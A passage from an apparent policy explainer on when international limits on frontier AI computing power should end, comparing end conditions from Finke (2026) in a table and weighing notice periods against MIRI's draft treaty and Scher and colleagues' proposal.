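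### When should a limit end?

Both kinds of limit need an end point. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. It then grades several conditions for relaxing limits on AI, including these four.

| Condition | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
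|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The end condition that best reflects the risk has little precedent. A time limit is simple, but developers could spend the period preparing to restart at full speed. An absence of incidents is easy to check, but somebody who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident. Finke adds that a ban on particular abilities, such as doing a large share of today's intellectual work, might need no end condition because it would cover only what is dangerous. But nobody can yet define those abilities in a way that developers couldn't evade.

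Finke recommends five-year limits on computing power, during which a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing them. If states can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the limits by two years or end them. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to build one.

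Four months' notice would be too short for the two-signal clause, because a state could leave before the six months of limits ended. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, which would prevent this. If the states can't agree on an extension, Finke's limits expire, which favours a government that wants to resume. Scher and colleagues' limits continue until the dangers have passed, which favours one that wants to wait.
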